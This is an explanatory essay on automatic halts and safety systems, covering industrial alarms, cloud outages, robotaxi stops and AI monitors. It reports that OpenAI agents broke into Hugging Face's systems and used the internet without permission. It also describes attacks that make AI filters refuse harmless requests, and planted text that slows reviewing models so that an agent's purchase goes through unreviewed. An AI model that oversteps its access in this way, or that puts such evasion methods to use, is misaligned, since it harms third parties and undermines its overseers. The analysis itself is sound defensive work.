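On 24 July 1994, after a lightning strike, an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A valve had stayed shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the operators eventually noticed the problem and tried to send the excess to a flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system overflowed, a corroded pipe gave way and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. Rebuilding cost about £48 million.

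In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the British safety regulator (the Health and Safety Executive), lists too many alarms among the things that went wrong, because they made the operators' response less effective. The control screens also gave no overview of the process.

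One real disturbance can push dozens of readings past their limits and set off so many alarms that operators cannot read them all in time to find the one that matters. Engineers call this an alarm flood. It differs from alarm fatigue because each alarm may be correct and operators may still trust them.

The *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* from IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, recommends limiting alarms to a number that the operator can effectively monitor. EEMUA, the equipment users' association, says in its alarm guide, Publication 191, that an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. A nurse with two of the San Francisco beds would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

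The Milford Haven accident supports the case for automatic trips. The regulator criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An automatic trip on the right reading would have shut it down without anyone first having to sort through the alarms or accept the loss of production. The refinery's operators, Texaco and Gulf Oil, later paid fines of almost £200,000 for failing to ensure their safety systems were adequate and working, according to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000).

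### Switching the safeguard off

Hospital staff sometimes silence an alarm from the central desk without checking the patient, or disable it permanently because the noise bothers them. Drew and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration and a medical equipment association have warned that patients have died after staff silenced alarms.

Something similar happened on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion killed 11 people in April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that the general alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for about a year. The sensors still reported fire and gas to a control panel, but the alarm no longer sounded automatically, so someone had to decide whether to trigger it. Williams said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. The rig's owner, Transocean, defended the setting as a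 way to avoid a general alarm over every minor problem.

People can easily come to believe that bypassing a halt is harmless. If real danger arises once in ten years, the chance that it arises during a particular four-hour bypass is about 1 in 22,000. Someone could bypass the halt every week for a whole career, avoid several false trips, and probably never see a bad result. But a bypass left in place for a year has about a 1 in 10 chance of coinciding with real danger. Making bypasses expire after a few hours unless renewed would prevent much of this risk and still let technicians do their tests.

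### Does full automation cure alarm fatigue?

A fully automatic halt solves part of the problem. It acts at once, however many false trips came before, so the response to a real danger is not delayed ten minutes by a tired nurse or half an hour while an engineer assesses an alert. People also cannot overlook a trip as they might an alarm, because the system stays stopped until somebody restarts it.

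A false trip is more annoying than a false alarm. Staff can keep working while an alarm rings, but after a trip they lose production or service until the restart. That gives them a stronger reason to bypass an automatic halt than to silence an alarm, and it puts them under pressure to restart quickly.

Suppose a halt trips 250 times for every real danger, as in the earlier cost example. If each investigation takes half an hour, staff spend 125 hours for each real danger. They will soon expect every trip to be false, and some will restart the system after only a quick look. A latching halt then gives little more protection than one that resets itself.

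In the gauge experiment, students whose aid gave false alarms failed to act on 7% of the true alarms. If reviewers wrongly released the same share of genuine trips, a halt that caught 95% of dangers would permanently stop only about 88% of them. The real share of wrongly released trips could be lower, since reviewers have more time than the students did, or higher, since they see far fewer genuine cases.

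Careful investigation is practical only when trips are rare. Staff at a reactor that trips once every two or three years can follow the rule, introduced after the Salem failures, that they analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. A team whose AI monitor stops 250 agents a day would need about 16 people working full time to spend half an hour reviewing each stop.

Some AI agents ask a person to approve each risky action. An approval prompt is in effect a small fail-closed halt, because the agent waits until the person responds. When nearly every request is harmless, a person who approves everything without reading will almost always be right, and will get more done than a careful colleague. The Philadelphia nurses give some reason to hope that people can learn which requests deserve attention. But they knew their patients, and a person supervising many agents may know little about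 what each one is doing.

A developer can test its reviewers by occasionally staging a trip in which the halt is warranted and counting how many reviewers release the agent. The staged trips have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests and keep releasing the agent in all other cases without looking closely. The developer can also record how long each investigation takes and how often staff bypass the halt. If reviews become shorter while the share of false trips stays the same, staff have probably stopped looking closely.

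## How do outages and attackers set off a halt?

Automatic safeguards caused four large outages between 2019 and 2026. The outages began with bad data, an expired certificate or a badly handled restart. Attackers can also set off a halt to shut out legitimate users, which is a denial-of-service attack. Engineers can limit both problems, but nearly every method reduces protection somewhat.

### A restart at OpenAI

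In software, a circuit breaker pauses an operation when something seems to be going wrong. In early 2026, a breaker at OpenAI paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to the company's AI models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information about which machines were running which models. When the pause ended on 4 March, all the queued changes ran at once.

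The changes took many of the programs that run the models out of service at once. Requests to several models failed or slowed down for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the machines by hand. OpenAI (2026) did not give the reason for the original pause, so the trip itself may have been correct. The restart caused the damage, as it did for investors whose orders were still waiting when Berkshire Hathaway's shares reopened.

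OpenAI plans to prevent queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause. This staged restart takes longer. Suppose 100 machines serve users, 30 of them are waiting to move to another model, and each move takes a machine offline for five minutes. Moving all 30 together removes 30% of capacity for five minutes, while moving two at a time never removes more than 2% but takes 75 minutes. Meanwhile, some models are short of capacity, and if one of the queued changes is a security fix, the system stays exposed for longer.

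A staged restart would still carry out decisions based on old information, only more slowly. Discarding the queue avoids that, as it would have with the Berkshire orders, but may lose a change that somebody needed. OpenAI also wants its systems to detect outdated information better and its staff to see more easily when a breaker is active and what it is affecting.

### Google's blank fields

On 12 June 2025, a policy update with some blank fields disrupted Google Cloud around the world. A Google system called Service Control checks every request from outside programs against the customer's permissions and usage limits. Two weeks before the outage, engineers had added a new check to this system. They released the code one region at a time, but the new check never ran during the release because it needed a certain kind of policy to activate it.

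The 12 June update was such a policy, and Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. Without it, Google's services rejected valid requests.

Ventrata's notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report on an outage that affected Ventrata's online checkouts and payments. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built a "red button" to switch off only the new check, and they had rolled it out everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Recovery in one large American region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

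Programs can avoid this kind of pile-up by waiting before each retry, doubling the wait after every failure and adding a random amount so that they do not all retry at the same time. Service Control lacked this feature, and Google promised to check that its systems have it. This method barely reduces protection, although some copies come back later than they could have.

Google also promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks. The loss of protection depends on the check. If a usage limit fails open for an hour, some customers may use more than their share and slow the service for others. If a permission check fails open, strangers may be able to read private files. Splitting the system lets engineers choose whether each function fails open or closed, and they would be wise to have permission checks fail closed.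 Usage limits also need some care, because if a limit is designed to fail open, anyone who wants to exceed it has a reason to make it crash.

### Cloudflare's missing scores

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One part scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), using a file of traits that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over the software's limit of 200 traits.

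Cloudflare was running two versions of the software at the time. The newer version returned error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which treated a missing score as a very bad one. Websites that blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while websites that did not use the scores were unaffected. Whether the older version failed open or closed depended on each customer's settings.

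A filter in this position can also keep using the last file that worked. Cloudflare (2025) restored most traffic this way, but staff had to do it by hand, about three hours after the first errors. An automatic fallback would miss bots that only the new file could identify. This loss is small while the old file is minutes old, but it grows if nobody notices that the updates have stopped.

Cloudflare could also test each file on a small share of its machines before sending it to the rest. It distributes the files quickly because attackers change tactics quickly, so an hour-long test would give each new attack an extra hour against most websites. A few minutes might be enough, since the fault showed up soon after the software loaded a bad file.

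The fault was hard to recognise because at first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network recovered whenever a good one arrived and then failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down as well, and some staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare did not stop distributing the files until 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors.

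### Firefox's expired certificate

The Firefox browser disables any add-on that lacks a valid digital signature. Its maker, Mozilla, introduced the rule in 2015 after serious problems with malicious add-ons. By 2019 there were more than 15,000 add-ons, and nearly all of their signatures depended on one certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date. When that certificate expired on the evening of 3 May 2019, California time, add-ons stopped working for millions of people.

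Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, trace the failure to conflicting assumptions. The teams who ran the signing systems knew that the shared certificate was going to expire, but believed that Firefox ignored its expiry date. The teams who worked on the browser knew that it ignored the expiry dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but may not have realised that it still checked the date on the shared one. Nobody had tested what would happen when the shared certificate expired.

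Luckily, browsers rechecked their add-ons only about once a day, each at its own time. If those times were evenly spread, about 4% of users lost their add-ons each hour. Mozilla used the delay to send an instruction to skip the recheck, which protected people whose add-ons still worked. In effect, this made the safeguard fail open until Mozilla withdrew the instruction. During that time, those browsers would also have missed an add-on whose signature was invalid for a legitimate reason.

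The full repair was slower. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), an engineer had to drive to a secure site where the company kept its master key offline. Mozilla began sending out a new certificate in just under nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether the certificate needed to be valid only when Mozilla signed the add-on. Under that rule, an expired certificate would prevent new signatures, but existing add-ons would keep working. This much narrower halt would be sensible because a certificate's age is little indication of whether an add-on is malicious. Mozilla could still block known malicious add-ons individually.

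The narrower rule is less secure in one way, because an expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen signing key. If Firefox ignored the date, a thief could sign malicious add-ons years later and backdate them, unless an independent service recorded when each signature was made. The same choice arises for AI chips that would stop when a licence expires.

### Keeping a fault from spreading

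Google and Cloudflare each sent a bad update to machines around the world within minutes, and the software on those machines had to process it before ordinary requests could pass. Firefox had the same weakness without any update, because one certificate's expiry date applied to nearly every add-on. In 2024, a faulty price band similarly halted trading in about 40 stocks.

Engineers can limit such faults by dividing a system into failure domains, parts that can break without stopping one another. Suppose a shared check fails once a year and stops everyone for an hour. If ten independent copies each serve a tenth of the users and each fail once a year, the average user still loses an hour a year. But the users never all lose service together, and their traffic may be able to move to a working copy. The total loss falls only if staff learn from the first failure. For example, if a bad update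 caused it and staff hold that update back from the other nine copies, the loss is a tenth as large.

Separate domains also delay necessary blocks. When a company discovers a stolen password, it wants to block that password everywhere at once, but a staged update would leave it working in the last region until the update arrives. The company could release emergency blocks immediately and stage everything else, but then a mistake in an emergency block would reach everyone. Google has promised to copy data between regions in stages, even where the business needs settings to match worldwide almost instantly. Cloudflare plans more global kill switches that turn off individual features. These should shorten the next outage, but using one by mistake or maliciously could remove a protection from the whole network.

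Recovery tools, most of all, need to keep working when the system they help repair fails. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status service. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they could not see what had failed. Most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare test for human visitors, which had stopped working. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the same page for another 50 minutes. Mozilla had to deliver its repair as a special add-on, signed with the new certificate, and could not reach everyone that way.

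An emergency login that skips the normal checks would help in an outage, but it would also give intruders another way in. Customers take a similar risk when they route their website's traffic around Cloudflare to get visitors back, because they lose its filtering. After the outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies, including who had approved such changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

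### Triton, 2017

Cloudflare's staff briefly mistook a fault for an attack. Engineers at a Saudi refinery failed to recognize a real attack in 2017 because they thought it was a fault, so the intruders had two more months to work.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes the events at the refinery, Petro Rabigh. Intruders had entered its office network by May 2017 and from there reached the safety instrumented system. On 2 June their malicious software, later named Triton, accidentally tripped one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week. On 4 August, six controllers tripped and the refinery stopped for another 10 days, and this time investigators found the intrusion.

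The intruders do not seem to have wanted either shutdown. A US indictment accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part. In the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Researchers at the security company FireEye, quoted by TechTarget, concluded that the attacker wanted something beyond a shutdown, because the attacker could have shut the plant down directly but kept trying to install working code.

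The August trip came after a check found that the program code on redundant processors didn't match. An engineer looking only at the gauges would have called it a false trip, because no dangerous pressure or temperature had set it off. A fail-open controller might have reported the mismatch and kept the refinery running with a compromised safety system. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) credits the safe shutdown with starting the investigation that uncovered the malware.

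Idaho National Laboratory puts the revenue lost in August at about $938,000, or about $94,000 a day. That seems low for an entire refinery, but even a much larger loss would have been worth it to find the intruders before they could cause an explosion. The engineers could have found them two months earlier if they had looked beyond a mechanical explanation for the June trip. A safeguard that trips without an obvious cause may be faulty, or someone may be tampering with it.

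FireEye's observation also means that an intruder who reaches a safety controller can stop the plant at will. One defence is an authenticated trigger, which accepts a command only from someone who can prove their identity. But a lost key or an expired certificate may then prevent a legitimate person from stopping the plant. It therefore makes sense to authenticate remote commands and leave the emergency push button on the wall open to anyone, since a person has to be there to misuse it.

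Authentication does not stop an attacker from blocking a signal the halt depends on, or from feeding a false reading to a genuine sensor. It is also a weak defence for AI monitors, because they usually act on the content of a request or document, and proving who sent it does not show that it is harmless.

### Provoking an AI filter

Many AI services use a separate model to screen requests and refuse harmful ones. Most security research concerns how to get harmful requests past such a filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how an attacker could make the filter refuse harmless requests. In their main tests, the attacker could add a short piece of text to the victim's requests, which made Llama Guard 3, a filter published by Meta, refuse more than 97% of harmless requests.

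That attack relied on access to the filter's internal workings. Without that access, the rate was still up to 87% for Llama Guard 3, but below 16% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refuses requests itself. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. The attack also worked better on Llama Guard 3 than on the first version of the filter. Apparently its developers had improved it in other ways without making it any harder to trigger.

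Some models refuse harmless requests even when no attacker is involved. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to safety training, which can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless cues that appeared in harmful examples. Attackers may also be able to exploit these cues.

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences. Both made the attack less effective, but with either in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and refused more than 10% of harmless ones, even when there was no attack. An operator using either defence would have given up most of the filter's protection to keep the service available. An attacker might try to cause enough false trips that staff weaken the filter or switch it off, and then send the harmful request it would have stopped.

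A narrower attack works on AI systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) reports that one planted document can make such a system refuse to answer a particular question. The most effective documents were easy to detect, and the researchers left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

Operators can limit the damage by making each refusal as narrow as possible. A user can rephrase a single rejected request, but if the filter suspends accounts after several rejections, an attacker who provokes refusals can lock the user out. However, narrower refusals let a malicious user keep trying. A sensible compromise is to slow the account down after repeated refusals and have a person check before suspending it. Zhang and colleagues also advise users who see many failures to inspect their own software for tampering.

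### When the check takes too long

A filter that reasons about each case may be harder to fool, but an attacker can try to slow it down. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that review an agent's actions before the agent takes them. They planted text in material the agent would read, which made the reviewing model reason for far longer than necessary. In a test with ten online shopping tasks, the average review time rose from 1.3 seconds to 35 seconds.

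Zhou and colleagues then set a time limit of 30 seconds and tried both defaults.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Reviews that ran out of time | What happened to those actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 | – |
| Attack, allow by default | 6 of 10 | 17 | The agent carried them out without review |
| Attack, block by default | 3 of 10 | 34 | The guardrail blocked them |

Of the 55 actions the agent attempted, 34 were blocked. When the default was to allow actions instead, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase that no safeguard had reviewed. Ten tasks are too few to show that allowing by default made the agent more useful than it was without an attack. The reviewing model, GPT-4o mini, was also small and older. The same text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 28, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, by a factor of about 7.

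Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether late reviews block actions or allow them, which is true if one default covers every action. An operator can instead set a default for each type of action. If the operator blocks payments but allows page views when a review is late, the attacker can still prevent purchases but cannot get one through unreviewed, and the agent can keep browsing. The operator gives up some protection on the actions that go ahead unreviewed. Even opening a page can leak private information if the agent includes it in the web address, so few types of action should fail open.

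The attack can also spread to agents that never read the planted text. In another test, four agents shared one reviewing model. A single affected agent occupied it for more than 12 minutes, the others waited about two minutes each, and the system's total output fell by 23%. Separate reviewers would keep the other agents running but use more computing power. Capping the time that any one agent can occupy the shared reviewer would use less, although it may also cut off the review of a complicated action that needs longer.

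## What if stopping is not the safe state?

A halt protects people only if the stopped system is less dangerous than the running one. For a driverless car, that depends on where it stops, what is behind it and how many other cars stop at the same time. Driverless taxis have the longest public record of automatic stops by AI systems, and large numbers of them have blocked roads at once in San Francisco and Wuhan. Designers can instead keep the system running with reduced function after a fault, but this needs spare equipment and creates new ways to fail.

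### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A level 4 system has to reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 system may hand over to a human driver when it reaches its limits.

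The standard accepts stopping in the current lane as well as at the roadside. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a "floor" to the definition. In his view, a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

Whether a car with a failing sensor should stop immediately depends on the road. Suppose driving on to the next exit carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of a serious crash. If stopping in a motorway lane carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, the car should drive on. On a quiet street, where stopping might carry a 1 in 100,000 risk, it should stop immediately. An automatic halt that responds the same way on both roads will be wrong on one of them, even if it detects the fault perfectly.

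### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some Waymo robotaxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped before the dark junctions. Others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

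Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But the software sometimes sends a request for confirmation before the car proceeds. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

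Each request was a small fail-closed halt, like an AI agent's approval prompt. Such halts work only while people can keep up with them. Suppose 50 remote staff each answer one request a minute and the cars together send 60 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, or how long its stalled cars blocked traffic.

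Stalled cars also blocked other robotaxis. Smith suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately. He also points out that a complete loss of wireless service would have left the cars without remote help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the concern that hundreds of frozen cars could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

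Waymo's main fix is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce false trips, but cars will cross some junctions without a check that the company had added out of caution. Waymo doesn't say how often those checks had caught a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the change removes. During the blackout, the company also paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, which is a much better safe state for a fleet than having each car stop wherever it is.

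California's AB 1777 partly addresses this problem. From July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A car that has stopped while waiting for remote help may be unable to comply.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The police blamed a suspected system failure. Caixin Global (2026) reports that this failure triggered safety stops, which would make the event a fail-closed halt across much of a fleet.

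The passengers could open the doors, but GDN Online reports that some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. One man told City News Service that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road with large trucks speeding past on both sides, and that his calls through the car's screen kept cutting off. The police reported no injuries, but Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles running into some of the stopped cars.

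When a car stops in a fast lane, its passengers have to find their own way to safety. The risk is greater when a hundred cars stop at once, because tow trucks, police and customer service staff cannot reach them all quickly. Testing one car at a time will not reveal this added risk.

Some robotaxis stall for reasons unrelated to safety halts. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 because they had run out of charge. The stalls also don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous overall than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers cause. But a crash rate for Waymo's own cars doesn't count harm to a patient whose ambulance was delayed by one of them.

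### The car that pulled over

Leaving the lane can be the wrong choice too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 8 miles per hour before it stopped again.

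Pulling over after a minor collision makes sense because it clears the road, but when a person is under the car, the only safe action is to stay still. Cruise's software was capable of either response, but it misclassified the crash and selected the wrong one. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

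A rule that every car must leave the lane would therefore have required the movement that further injured this pedestrian. Smith's comparison with a human driver works better in both cases. A careful driver would not park in a junction because the traffic lights were out, or drive off after hitting someone.

### Braking for no reason

Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which slows the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. If the system mistakes a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, the car may brake sharply in fast traffic, and the driver behind may not react in time.

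In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Drivers said the braking could happen at random and several times on one journey. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem when it opened the case. The number of complaints does not indicate the false-trip rate, because most drivers never file one and some may complain about justified braking.

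A fault in the safeguard itself can have the same effect. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update had introduced a communication error that could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking.

NHTSA still considers automatic emergency braking well worth having, and estimated that its 2024 rule requiring it in new cars would save at least 360 lives a year. To check for false trips, the rule also requires cars to drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars without braking hard. Passing these tests shows only that a car handles those two situations, and real roads contain far more objects that can confuse a sensor.

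### Keeping part of the system running

A fail-operational system keeps working at a reduced level after a fault. If a driverless car's main computer fails, for example, a simpler backup might drive it slowly to the roadside. A car that failed open would keep driving as before.

Two computers can detect a fault by disagreeing, but the disagreement may not show which one is wrong. Three computers can identify the faulty one by 2-out-of-3 voting. After one has failed, a disagreement between the other two leaves no majority, so the system should already be on its way to a safe place. Designers can also use two computers if each reliably detects its own faults, but a fault that produces a plausible wrong answer is hard to detect.

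Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and the car needs five minutes to reach a safe place after the first failure. If failures are independent, the chance that the backup also fails in those five minutes is about 1 in 120,000. If the car keeps driving on the backup for ten hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000, so the reduced mode needs a time limit.

Common-cause failures matter far more. If 5% of failures affect both computers, a short drive to the roadside does not help in those cases. A backup with different software and a separate power supply would help, but the company would then have to build and maintain two systems.

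Testing also becomes harder. A system with ten parts that can each fail has one normal condition, ten with a single fault and 45 with two faults. A simple halt can stop the system in all 55 faulty conditions. A fail-operational system has to identify which condition it is in and what it can still do safely. An error at that step can cause harm, as the Cruise car shows.

This extra cost is hard to avoid for an aircraft, but stopping is usually good enough for a delivery robot that moves at walking pace on a pavement.

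### Emergency actions for robots and agents

A cheaper design blocks most actions after a fault but still allows a few emergency ones. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes this for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator first signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places. One gate checks each proposed action against the mission, and another checks that it is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept the action.

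If a signature is invalid, a field is missing or the checking software fails, the gate rejects ordinary actions. But the operator can authorise a small set of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. A robot arm that has pinned someone to a wall could then let go even when it cannot verify its mission.

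An attacker could also exploit the emergency set by using false warnings to send a robot back to base repeatedly. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore want each emergency action to have narrow conditions. A designer can easily leave one out, as happened in their own prototype. The gate let a robot return to base because they had not encoded the rule that its battery had to be low. After they added the rule, the gate rejected the same action.

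In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 actions outside the mission, and the gate rejected them all. These results concern ordinary actions. The reported tests did not cover the emergency set during a gate failure, when the set would matter most.

Software agents can also stop at a bad moment. An agent that is moving customer records might have deleted the old copy but not yet finished writing the new one. A halt at that point loses data that would have survived if the agent had finished the job or never started it. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent complete and check the new copy before it deletes anything. They can also design the halt to finish or undo the current step before stopping the agent, provided the agent can't control how long this takes.

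### What has to survive a halt?

Hospitals, banks and water companies increasingly depend on AI, and a halt can harm people who never use the system directly. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the water right away, because the plants need days to recover.

The law gives little guidance on what to do when stopping is unsafe. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but according to Perez it does not define that state or explain how to reach it. American rules on hospital data, the electricity grid and banks cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

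Perez proposes a legal duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption. They would have to maintain only a defined minimum of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Each sector would have its own rules. The authority that can order a halt would also need its own plan, so that it does not depend on the system it is stopping.

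Suppose 15 patients an hour arrive at an emergency department. Its nurses can assess 20 an hour when AI writes the notes, but only 12 without it. After a six-hour halt, 18 people are still waiting. A sensible minimum would be a quick check of everyone on arrival, so that the 18 are those who can most safely wait. The nurses would need regular practice without the AI, and the hospital could test its plan by switching the AI off for an hour on a quiet day.

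People cannot take over every job when an AI system halts. A bank that uses AI to check thousands of payments a second for fraud could not check them by hand. It could fall back on simple rules, such as approving small payments from established customers and holding the rest. That limits the loss from fraud while still letting people buy food. But criminals would then have a reason to set off the halt, so the bank should also cap the total each customer can spend until the full checks return.

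The main objection to Perez's duty is its cost. Spare staff, paper forms and simpler software may use up much of the money that AI was supposed to save, and small hospitals would find this hardest. The expense is easier to justify where an interruption could kill people than where it would delay a refund. Backups also improve safety. If a hospital cannot function without its AI, the people in charge will hesitate to stop it even with good evidence that it is giving dangerous advice.

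A second AI model may be a cheaper fallback than extra staff, but it only works if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all users after a US government order about foreign access. Anyone using one as a backup for the other would have lost both.

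## Which automatic halts do AI developers use, and how often are they wrong?

AI developers commonly let software block a single answer or action, but a person still has to decide to stop a training run, at least at OpenAI. Anthropic has published the most useful error rates, for a filter that refuses about 1 in 2,000 requests. OpenAI and the chip maker NVIDIA have said much less about how often their monitors would stop harmless work. When danger is very rare, even a good monitor can stop a thousand harmless sessions for each dangerous one.

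### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in to 11 and 12 July and the alert that started the investigation to 19 July. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff missed or did not act on several early signs like these.

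OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure the company has since adopted. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

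This stop happens unless a person cancels it, which is one of the five degrees of automation described earlier. The half-hour deadline addresses the failure before July, when staff had warnings but stopped nothing. Under the new rule, an alert that nobody can explain should lead to a pause. The rule probably causes more false trips than one that requires proof of danger, because half an hour may be too short to clear a complicated but harmless case.

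Even when everyone keeps to these times, an agent may keep running for an hour after the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe issues, which would remove the wait but also the chance for staff to cancel a false trip before it does damage.

Neither of these two OpenAI posts gives a false-alarm rate. OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but while reviewing the incident it used hindsight to make a monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitor benefited from that work, a test on the same incident would overstate its performance.

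The July failure happened partly because OpenAI was not monitoring the evaluations in which the trouble arose, though it was already monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. A monitor that catches 90% of dangers in the work it covers, but covers only 80% of the work, catches 72% overall if danger is equally likely everywhere. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

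### NVIDIA's Sentry and OpenShell

*NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 28 September 2026) introduced a two-layer design for halting agents. The software layer, OpenShell, runs each agent in an isolated environment. The hardware layer, Sentry, monitors them from a separate processor.

OpenShell denies everything by default, and the operator grants the permissions that a task needs. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a supervisor program outside the agent checks the agent's requests and can let it read from a service but not write to it. If the operator forgets a permission the task needs, OpenShell blocks harmless work. OpenShell's "policy prover" uses formal logic to find permissions that go beyond a boundary set by the operator, but operators will probably discover missing permissions when an agent gets stuck.

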